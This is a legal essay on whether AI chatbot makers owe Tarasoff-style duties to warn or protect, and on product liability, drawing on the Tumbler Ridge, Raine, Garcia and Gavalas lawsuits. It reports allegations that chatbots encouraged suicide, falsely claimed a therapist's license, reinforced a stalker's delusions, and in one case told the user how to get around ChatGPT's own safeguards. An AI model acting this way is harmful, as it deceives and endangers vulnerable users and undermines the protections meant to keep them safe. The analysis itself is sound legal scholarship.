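Under a claimed-role standard, an accurate disclaimer can nearly settle the question, because the company has declined the role that would create the duties. But the disclaimer has to be true of the whole product. A company that disclaims therapy on its website while its chatbot claims a license has made both statements, and a court or regulator would have good reason to give more weight to the one the user was more likely to believe. Stopping the chatbot from claiming a license would help the company more than adding a second disclaimer.

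Under a functional-role standard, a disclaimer can't remove the duty, because the duty depends on what the assistant does. A disclaimer can still lower the skill the duty requires, since Section 299A of the Restatement makes an exception for people who make clear that they have less skill than usual. But a user who reads a disclaimer has not agreed to carelessness, and a company that knows its software misses obvious signs of danger could not excuse that by saying it employs no clinicians.

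Section 323, the rule on voluntary help, also limits what a disclaimer can do, because it covers carelessness that increased the risk as well as help that the person relied on. A clear notice may defeat the argument about reliance, but it doesn't change whether the assistant made things worse. Suppose that on the eleventh night the man writes that he is thinking of calling his sister, and the assistant persuades him not to bother her. That would increase his danger even if he had known all along that he was talking to a machine.

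## Would a duty to warn or protect others apply?

If a user tells an assistant that he is going to kill his neighbor, a disclaimer can't affect the neighbor, who hasn't seen it or accepted any terms of use and doesn't know the conversation took place. In nearly every American state, the law requires or allows a therapist who hears such a plan to break confidentiality to warn or protect the intended victim. Survivors and victims' families from a school shooting in Canada are now asking a federal court in California to hold OpenAI to a similar duty.

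### The *Tarasoff* case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

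Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, after her return, he went to her house and killed her. Nobody had warned her or her parents. This is her parents' account, which the appeal courts had to treat as true because the trial judge had dismissed the case without a trial.

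In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the therapists had a duty to warn Tarasoff. The court took the unusual step of rehearing the case, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) it replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should determine this under the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

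The court based this duty on a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough. It compared them to doctors who carelessly fail to diagnose a contagious disease. Other courts had held such doctors liable to the people their patients infected.

The justices called foreseeability the most important factor in deciding whether a duty exists, but they left open whether foreseeing an attack could create a duty without a special relationship. Their ruling on the campus police suggests that it usually doesn't. The officers knew about the threat and had Poddar in custody, yet the court held that they had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff. An AI company can argue that it resembles the police more than the therapists,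 since it learned of a danger without accepting anyone as a patient.

The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The court answered that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, that a wrong judgment doesn't prove negligence, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. The therapists in this case had also predicted the killing correctly. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to cases where the therapist had predicted violence, because he doubted that the profession had any real standards for predicting it.

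The majority told therapists to disclose no more confidential information than necessary and to do it discreetly, but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice Clark dissented, predicting that the duty would drive patients away from treatment and so increase violence. Researchers have since tested that prediction using homicide rates.

### How later law narrowed the duty

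California's legislature moved toward Mosk's position in 1985. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code protects psychotherapists from lawsuits over a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who should have noticed the danger but didn't is no longer liable. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains that a 2013 amendment changed "warn and protect" to "protect." Therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

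The rule for therapists varies by state. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to do so, and four that recognize no such duty. An AI company that wanted to follow the therapists' rule nationwide would therefore have to choose among several versions of it.

*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) limited the duty to identifiable victims before the California statute did. The county released a juvenile offender into his mother's custody although he had said that he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy who lived nearby. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local parents or the offender's mother. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because his threat applied to a large group of children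 rather than a particular child. The court also doubted that a general warning would make parents much more careful.

Some courts are less strict. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court allowed a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had killed a former girlfriend and her son, although the patient had not named them as targets. The court asked whether the victims were foreseeable. Under *Volk*, a user who writes about shooting people at "a school" might create a duty, even though that user has identified nobody under *Thompson*.

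In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a patient who threatens only herself. A psychiatrist had recorded that his patient, Tammy Bellah, was suicidal, and after she died of an overdose, her parents argued that he should have told them. The court reasoned that protecting a patient's confidences mattered more when nobody else was in danger. It accepted that ordinary good care requires a psychiatrist to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, but the parents had sued too late. So even if *Tarasoff* applied in full to the assistant at midnight, it would not require the assistant's maker to call the man's sister.

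California's current test comes from the state supreme court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports organizations for failing to protect them. Under the test, a court first asks whether a special relationship, or some other recognized circumstance, creates a duty to protect. If one does, the court then considers policy factors such as foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant, which can limit or remove the duty but cannot create one. The sport's governing body had a special relationship because it could control the coach, but the U.S. Olympic Committee did not have one.

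*Brown* makes it harder to sue an AI company. Plaintiffs have to establish the relationship before they can argue that the attack was foreseeable or that the company could easily have called the police.

### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. One lawsuit says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting.

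Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a police referral required (O'Leary, 2026). Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." *Tarasoff* required only a serious danger of violence, and California's statute requires a serious threat. Neither requires the violence to be imminent, so OpenAI's threshold was in that respect higher than the one California applies to therapists. For example, a therapist whose patient described a detailed plan to kill a named person next spring could not safely wait until the attack was imminent before acting.

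O'Leary's letter also described looser criteria for referring users. OpenAI can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact point, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

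The date of those changes could matter in court. Federal evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using improvements to prove negligence, but only if they were made after the injury, because the rules are meant to avoid discouraging companies from making them. O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago," but OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If the looser criteria were in place before February 10, the families could ask why OpenAI hadn't rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

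### The Canadian government's response

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. According to The Logic, ministers said that if the company did not change its protocols quickly, they would legislate the changes through two new bills on privacy and online harms. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March, Solomon asked chief executive Sam Altman to have the company reassess whether any message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The two had also reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

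Canadian specialists disagreed about whether the country needed a reporting law. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, saw a gap because restricting who may use chatbots would not establish what a company should do when its systems detected alarming behavior from a user of any age. Geist, a law professor at the same university, argued for more transparency about companies' practices instead of a duty to report to police. Experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also urged caution.

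Transparency would at least have made OpenAI's threshold public before the shooting, so outsiders could have objected to its requirement that a threat be imminent. But it would not have given the victims' families a right to compensation.

### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, alleging that the company was negligent and had aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Altman apologized to the community for not alerting the police. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own suit, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

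The most serious allegation is that OpenAI's investigators thought the account posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that this was false and that public relations played no part in the decision. If OpenAI did reject such a recommendation, the case resembles *Tarasoff*, where a superior overruled the psychologist who wanted to act.

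OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In its motions, it said the shooting involved British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under British Columbia's wrongful death rules.

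McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that on November 18 the company asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument fits better when the families blame the shooting on something ChatGPT wrote, because they are then asking the court to punish words. ChatGPT's words are mostly irrelevant if the families instead blame a decision by OpenAI's staff not to call the police.

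In early December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss.

### Was ChatGPT enough like a therapist?

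In an October filing, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relied on *Tarasoff* to argue that OpenAI owed a duty comparable to a therapist's because some people, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist. OpenAI answered that neither the company, nor Altman, nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

That answer works better against the statute than against *Tarasoff*. Section 43.92 covers psychotherapists as California law defines them, and a chatbot is hard to fit into that definition. But the statute protects therapists from lawsuits and doesn't rule out a duty for anyone else. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the court based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly wonders in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*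 (2026) whether a duty to warn would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist."

If OpenAI wins the argument about licensing, it won't count as a psychotherapist and can't use the protection psychotherapists have. If a court still found a special relationship, the company might face the older, broader duty, which covers dangers it should have recognized as well as threats it actually received. A judge would probably avoid holding a software company to a stricter rule than a psychiatrist, and *Brown*'s second step gives judges a way to narrow the duty.

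*Nally*, the case about the church counselors, is a bigger obstacle to the families than the licensing point. The families can argue that *Nally* involved a suicide and volunteer counselors, while they are suing a business over a threat to other people. But a court that wouldn't find a special relationship between a pastor and a man he had counseled face to face may hesitate to find one between a company and an account holder.

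The strength of Stacey's argument could depend on the newly released chats. ChatGPT had at least part of a therapist's role if Van Rootselaar confided in it for months about her mental health, but calling it her therapist would be hard to justify if she mostly asked about guns. In that case, the families would do better to focus on any help it gave her. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her how to get around its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. A claim based on that advice would not depend on a special relationship in the same way, because it would allege that the product itself contributed to the harm.

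### Knowledge, victims and the power to act

Suppose a man who has been talking to an AI counselor for twelve nights writes that he is going to kill his sister's husband, who gets home from a trip on Friday. A therapist in California who heard this would have to notify the husband and the police, because the threat is serious and the victim is identifiable. The AI company has received the same words, but possibly no one there has read them.

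Courts haven't decided whether a company knows what a user has typed to its model. Its knowledge is easier to prove if software flagged the conversation, and easier still if an employee read it and thought the threat was real. The Tumbler Ridge families allege all of that, which makes their case on knowledge about as strong as it could be. They may have more trouble with *Thompson*, because unless the chats identified the school or particular people, OpenAI can argue that the threat was as general as the one against the neighborhood's children. The families can reply that they wanted one call to the RCMP, which is much more practical than warning a whole neighborhood. But the parents in *Thompson* also complained that nobody had told the police, and they still lost.

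A stalking case against OpenAI avoids that problem. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges the company knew how dangerous her stalker was but didn't cut off his account or warn the people he had named in his chats. She also says OpenAI had once deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the logs contain serious threats against her by name, she is as identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff was, but she would still have to show a special relationship.

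The company can close an account in seconds, and its payment or login records may help police find the user, but it can't examine the user, have the user committed or keep watch after the user leaves. Closing the account can make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor someone it has just judged to be dangerous. Van Rootselaar opened a new account after the ban. A therapist who responded to a patient's violent fantasies by canceling the remaining appointments and telling nobody would have a hard time arguing that this protected anyone.

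A police report might not have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police in *Tarasoff* let Poddar go after a psychologist told them about the threat. OpenAI's references to local police and gun regulation suggest that it will also blame other institutions. That argument would concern causation, which a jury would normally consider only if the judge found a duty.

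Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for the company than for a therapist. California law makes conversations with a psychotherapist privileged, with an exception for dangerous patients, but chats with an assistant have no comparable privilege. Federal law on stored communications lets the providers it covers give messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, though courts haven't settled how it applies to AI assistants. Lior argues that these weaker protections make a duty to warn easier to justify.

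Users may need privacy just as much even though the law protects it weakly. The majority in *Tarasoff* recognized that therapy encourages patients to express violent threats that they almost never carry out, and that routine disclosure would damage treatment. Some people may tell an assistant about such thoughts because they assume no person will read them. OpenAI's founder has compared chats with an assistant to privileged conversations with therapists, according to the Tech Policy Lab. If legislators accepted that comparison, they would also have a good reason to adopt the exception for dangerous patients.

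### How many alarms would be false

A therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients, while the largest assistants have about a billion users. So few of those users are planning to attack anyone that even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant has one billion users in a year and 1,000 of them are planning to kill someone. A detector catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, so it raises 900 true alarms and about one million false ones. If the company sent every alarm to the police, officers would investigate more than 1,000 people with no such plan for each planner they found.

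Human review greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. If reviewers correctly confirm 90 percent of the true alarms and dismiss 99 percent of the false ones, 810 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones remain, or roughly one real case in 13. The company could also raise the detector's threshold so that it flags only the most alarming conversations. Suppose it then catches 50 percent of the planners but wrongly flags only 0.001 percent of other users.

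| Invented example | Real planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are real | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Detector and human review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% | 190 |
| Higher threshold alone | 500 | about 10,000 | 4.8% | 500 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 450 | about 100 | 82% | 550 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. False alarms that get past a higher threshold look more like real threats, so reviewers would find them harder to dismiss. If reviewers dismissed only 90 percent of them, about 1,000 harmless users would still be reported, and fewer than a third of the reports would be real.

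A large AI company could afford the staff for a million reviews, which at ten minutes each would take a little over 80 people a year. The more serious problem is that employees would read the private conversations of a million people who were not planning anything. Raising the threshold protects most of those people, but in this example more than half of the planners go unreported.

Any threshold for flagging users would miss some attackers or flag some harmless people, so a fair duty could not require a company to catch every attacker. Courts would also have to guard against hindsight, because a jury would hear about the one user who killed someone but little about the thousands who wrote similar things and harmed no one. Under *Tarasoff*, courts address this by asking whether the therapist's judgment was reasonable, which works because the profession has standards to compare it with. No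 equally established standard exists yet for reviewing chatbot conversations.

The numbers help OpenAI less in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the families say that the company's software and reviewers had both already found the danger, and that the company then decided not to report it.

### Lior's proposal for a narrow duty

Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes that a company have a duty to warn only after an AI system has flagged a user's behavior and humans have reviewed it. The duty would apply first to the most serious and credible threats. Courts could then ask, as in an ordinary negligence case, whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it. They would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, or work out why a model produced a particular reply.

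This rule is attractive mainly because it doesn't require companies to monitor users more than they already do. Federal law similarly requires online providers to report child sexual abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. The comparison isn't perfect, because possessing such an image is already a crime, while a violent message may be fiction, anger or a joke, so someone has to predict what the user will do.

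Lior accepts that the difficulty of predicting violence is a serious problem. Even trained therapists struggle with it, and content reviewers are not clinicians. OpenAI has partly answered the objection by bringing in mental health and behavioral experts, but they may not predict violence well either. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of someone already distressed.

A broad duty could also increase surveillance of users. Lior warns that companies might watch users more closely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that governments could collect and misuse what the companies found. A law that effectively forced companies to search conversations for the police could raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Limiting the duty to conversations that companies have already flagged and read reduces this danger, though companies could still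 respond by flagging more.

Lior also worries about the opposite response. If a company becomes liable once its employees know about a threat, it has a reason to keep them from finding out. It could turn off the detector, or keep the detector and stop asking people to read what it flagged. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, because it is now clear that serious harm can happen. But the narrow version of the duty makes that harder, because it applies only after human review, and a company could avoid it by never reviewing anything.

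Legislators could close this gap by also requiring reasonable monitoring and review, but that would broaden the duty and strengthen the objections about surveillance. It might be safer to let each company decide how much to monitor but require it to publish how many conversations it flags, reviews and refers. That would combine Lior's duty with the transparency Geist wants, and a company that suddenly stopped monitoring would at least have to disclose that. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. He goes further and favors requiring companies to report violent threats.

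### *Gavalas v. Google* and danger to the user

Lior also considers extending the duty to cover users who may harm themselves, and uses *Gavalas v. Google* as the example. Jonathan Gavalas killed himself on October 2, 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that his son had formed a romantic attachment to its Gemini chatbot and that Gemini had encouraged him to die so the two could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video in which he wept and said he loved Gemini.

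The weight of the thirty-eight flags as evidence depends on what triggered them and who saw them. If the system flags any mention of sex or self-harm, a heavy user might collect dozens without being in unusual danger. If employees read several of the flagged conversations and took no action on the account, Google's position would be much worse. Lior's trigger for the narrow duty requires human review, so the number of flags alone would not create that duty.

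*Tarasoff* is a poor basis for the father's case in California. In *Bellah*, the court refused to make a psychiatrist warn a suicidal patient's parents, and in *Nally*, the court later declined to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. Google also had no outside victim to notify. Lior suggests that Google could have restricted the account or alerted the authorities, and that users might name an emergency contact in advance. Those steps could be sensible, but a court would need a basis other than *Tarasoff* to require them.

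Federal judge Seeborg, refusing to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, wrote that theories such as failure to warn depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between harm to others and self-harm, according to the Daily Journal. A company with evidence that its product can worsen suicidal thoughts may know much less about whether it makes users violent toward others.

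No court appears to have decided whether the 38 flags gave Google a duty to step in, and the complaint's account has not been proven. The father's main claims don't depend on such a duty. He alleges that Google designed Gemini defectively, failed to warn about its dangers and was negligent on the same grounds. If he can prove that Gemini urged his son to die, he can argue that Google's product helped cause the death, even if no one at the company read the conversations.

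## What duties could apply without treating the assistant as a clinician?

Most of the families suing AI companies argue that the chatbot was a badly designed product, or that its maker was careless in a way any business can be. Neither argument requires a court to decide that the chatbot was a therapist. Outside these lawsuits, the law professor Jack Balkin has proposed special duties for companies that hold sensitive data, and the FDA already regulates software that treats illness.

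### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for injuries the defect causes, so it can be liable even if it was careful. The defect may be a flawed design or a missing warning.

Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product's design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design helped cause the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. For a chatbot, the alleged defect might be a tendency to agree with users, or the lack of anything that interrupts a conversation about self-harm.

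A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew about or could have discovered. If the danger is that long conversations with a chatbot could deepen a user's depression, a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't disclose that risk. The plaintiff also has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, for example because a parent would have removed the app.

Neither claim depends on a professional role, but strict liability requires a product. Companies argue that a chatbot is a service and that its output is speech.

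### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he began using Character.AI in April 2023, mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and came to love one of them. He also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist. His parents took him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media because nobody had mentioned the app. In February 2024, Sewell killed himself moments after exchanging messages with the character he loved.

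In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The company, its founders and Google had asked her to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that the allegations were true.

Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about whether online platforms are. In California, a state court had found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court had allowed product claims over particular features of social media apps. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it lacked age checks and a way to report problems, and because its characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering and pretending to type. The sexual messages and the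 remarks about suicide were content, but Conway reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Conway decided less about free speech than many accounts suggest. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining what made it expressive. They could still try again with better arguments. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

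Of Conway's rulings, the one on negligence is the most useful to plaintiffs who want to avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a counselor. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, and Conway rejected her argument that control over the app could substitute for custody. But Florida law requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control that risk, to take precautions. Conway held that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app met this test. In California, where *Nally* limits claims over a failure to protect, a plaintiff would need to show that the chatbot made the danger worse.

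Conway also allowed Garcia's consumer protection claim, because Garcia had alleged that her son thought the characters were real. Garcia hadn't alleged that he believed any of the mental health characters held a license, so the therapist character's false professional title helped her case less than the design that made the software seem human.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused her son's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, and the settlements leave that prediction untested.

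### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing them, says that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. The parents have not yet had to prove any of this, and OpenAI disputes it.

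The parents claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That allegation could matter a great deal under the risk-benefit test because it suggests that a safer design already existed. OpenAI can answer that refusing to reproduce a novel does the user little harm, while ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager could leave him with nobody to talk to.

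On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Plaintiffs can use that admission to argue that users needed a specific warning, though they would still have to show what OpenAI knew before Adam's death in April 2025.

In February 2026 the judge in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated 12 suits, including the Raines', over their objection and with OpenAI's support, and paused them until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that in July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported 33 suits as of December 1, with Judge Ethan Schulman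 in charge. The Raines' claims have not reached a jury, and the litigation could last for years.

The first ruling could come from the federal suit that Judge Seeborg refused to pause. In that suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, makes similar claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

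OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability. Doctors and lawyers are exempt for the same reason, but the law holds them to a professional standard of care. Calling ChatGPT a service doesn't make OpenAI a clinician, because hotels and phone companies also provide services. But it does raise the question of what kind of service a suicidal user was receiving, and a company relying on a claimed-role standard would prefer to avoid that question.

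The plaintiffs argue in a memorandum filed in San Francisco Superior Court that ChatGPT's memory, displays of empathy and constant availability led people to treat it like a therapist or close friend. They call that confusion a danger of the design. On this theory, the company has a duty to keep people from mistaking ChatGPT for a therapist, which is almost the opposite of a duty to make it act like a good one.

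Four of the eight suits in the original request for coordination add a claim based on criminal law, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). They allege that OpenAI violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that the violation proves negligence. This argument fits better than a similar one based on a licensing law, because the ban is meant to prevent suicide. But the ban covers only deliberate acts. A chatbot's sentence may read as encouragement, but the plaintiffs would have to connect it to the intent of the company or someone in it.

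### Crisis features that fail

A company can also take on a duty by offering protection, because the Restatement's rule on undertakings requires anyone who starts to provide protection to use reasonable care.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that can notify a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Suppose a mother links her account to her son's because of a similar feature and stops checking his phone. An update then breaks the alerts, and nobody investigates even though the company's monitoring shows that none have gone out for two weeks. Her son writes about suicide every night of the second week. She has a good claim that the company ran the feature carelessly, because she relied on it in place of her own precautions.

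The claim is much weaker if nobody relied on the feature. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous intersection where a developer had been slow to install traffic signals. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous. An AI company could make the same argument about a detector that misses a suicidal user who had never heard of it, since the user would have been in equal danger if the company had never built it.

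The promise also limits the duty. A company that offers to display a crisis line number has to display it at the right time and make sure the number works. It hasn't agreed to assess anyone's risk, follow up the next day or find a therapist. Vague advertising could widen the promise, since a parent who reads that an app "keeps teens safe" may reasonably expect more than a phone number.

This rule gives companies a reason not to build crisis features, because a company without them can't be held liable for running them badly. Legislators can remove that reason by making some features compulsory. California's SB 243, for example, sets minimum rules on suicide protocols that apply regardless of what a company volunteered to do, and lets people sue for damages if a violation injures them.

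### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has to put another person's interests ahead of their own within the relationship. Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose data they collect. These people are in much the same position as doctors' patients, because they can't see what a company does with their information, they depend on its services, and the company encourages them to trust it.

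Under Balkin's proposal, companies would owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. They could still make money from users' data, but not by using it against them. The duty of loyalty would bar a company that runs an AI assistant from selling a user's account of his depression to an insurer, or timing offers of a more expensive subscription for when he is loneliest. It might also bar the company from training the assistant to prolong conversations that are making him worse. Balkin expected these duties to be narrower than a doctor's, so his proposal wouldn't by itself require a company to assess suicide risk or refer anyone to treatment.

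People can trust and depend on a product whatever the company calls it, so Balkin's proposal is close to a functional-role standard. But Balkin also gave weight to whether a company presents itself as trustworthy with people's information. A company that promised nothing about privacy could more easily argue that it never accepted the role.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main criticism, that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A doctor's fees don't normally depend on making patients worse, but a company funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer and reveal more. Khan and Pozen thought a vague duty of loyalty would do little about that conflict and might distract legislators from stronger measures, such as banning certain business models or limiting companies'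 market power.

Their shareholder argument is weaker than it appears, because directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Their argument about business models is stronger, though it applies less to an assistant funded by subscriptions than to one funded by advertising. A subscription business still gains from users who feel unable to leave.

Balkin's proposal drew on the idea that governments may regulate speech within professional relationships more freely than public debate, but the Supreme Court has since weakened that idea in *NIFLA* and *Chiles*. Rules about selling or reusing data are probably less vulnerable to challenge under those decisions than rules about what an assistant may say. No general American law makes AI companies information fiduciaries, so a user would have to rely on privacy statutes or the company's own promises.

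### Medical device law

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that offers a breathing exercise for everyday stress is therefore a wellness product, but it would probably be a device if it offered the same exercise to treat generalized anxiety disorder.

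The FDA's regulations define a product's intended use by the company's objective intent. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and other statements, and from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. In practice the statements usually matter most, because they are the clearest evidence and the company controls them, so this is largely a test of the role the company claims for its product. Design provides a limited check, since a company that built a twelve-week depression program with symptom scores would struggle to present it as a relaxation product. A company's knowledge that customers use its general product for treatment is much weaker evidence that it intended that use.

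A company whose product counts as a medical device may need to show the FDA that the product is reasonably safe and effective before selling it, and must then report serious injuries. The company owes these demanding duties to the agency. Patients can't sue under the federal device law, and the strictest form of FDA approval can block some state-law claims against the manufacturer.

When the FDA's advisory committee met in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would provide therapy to adults with major depressive disorder, then nonprescription versions and versions for children. Members discussed what evidence to require, how a device should respond to suicidal thoughts, and how to monitor a model whose behavior might change after release. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA,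 and the discussion began with a product that its maker openly offers as treatment.

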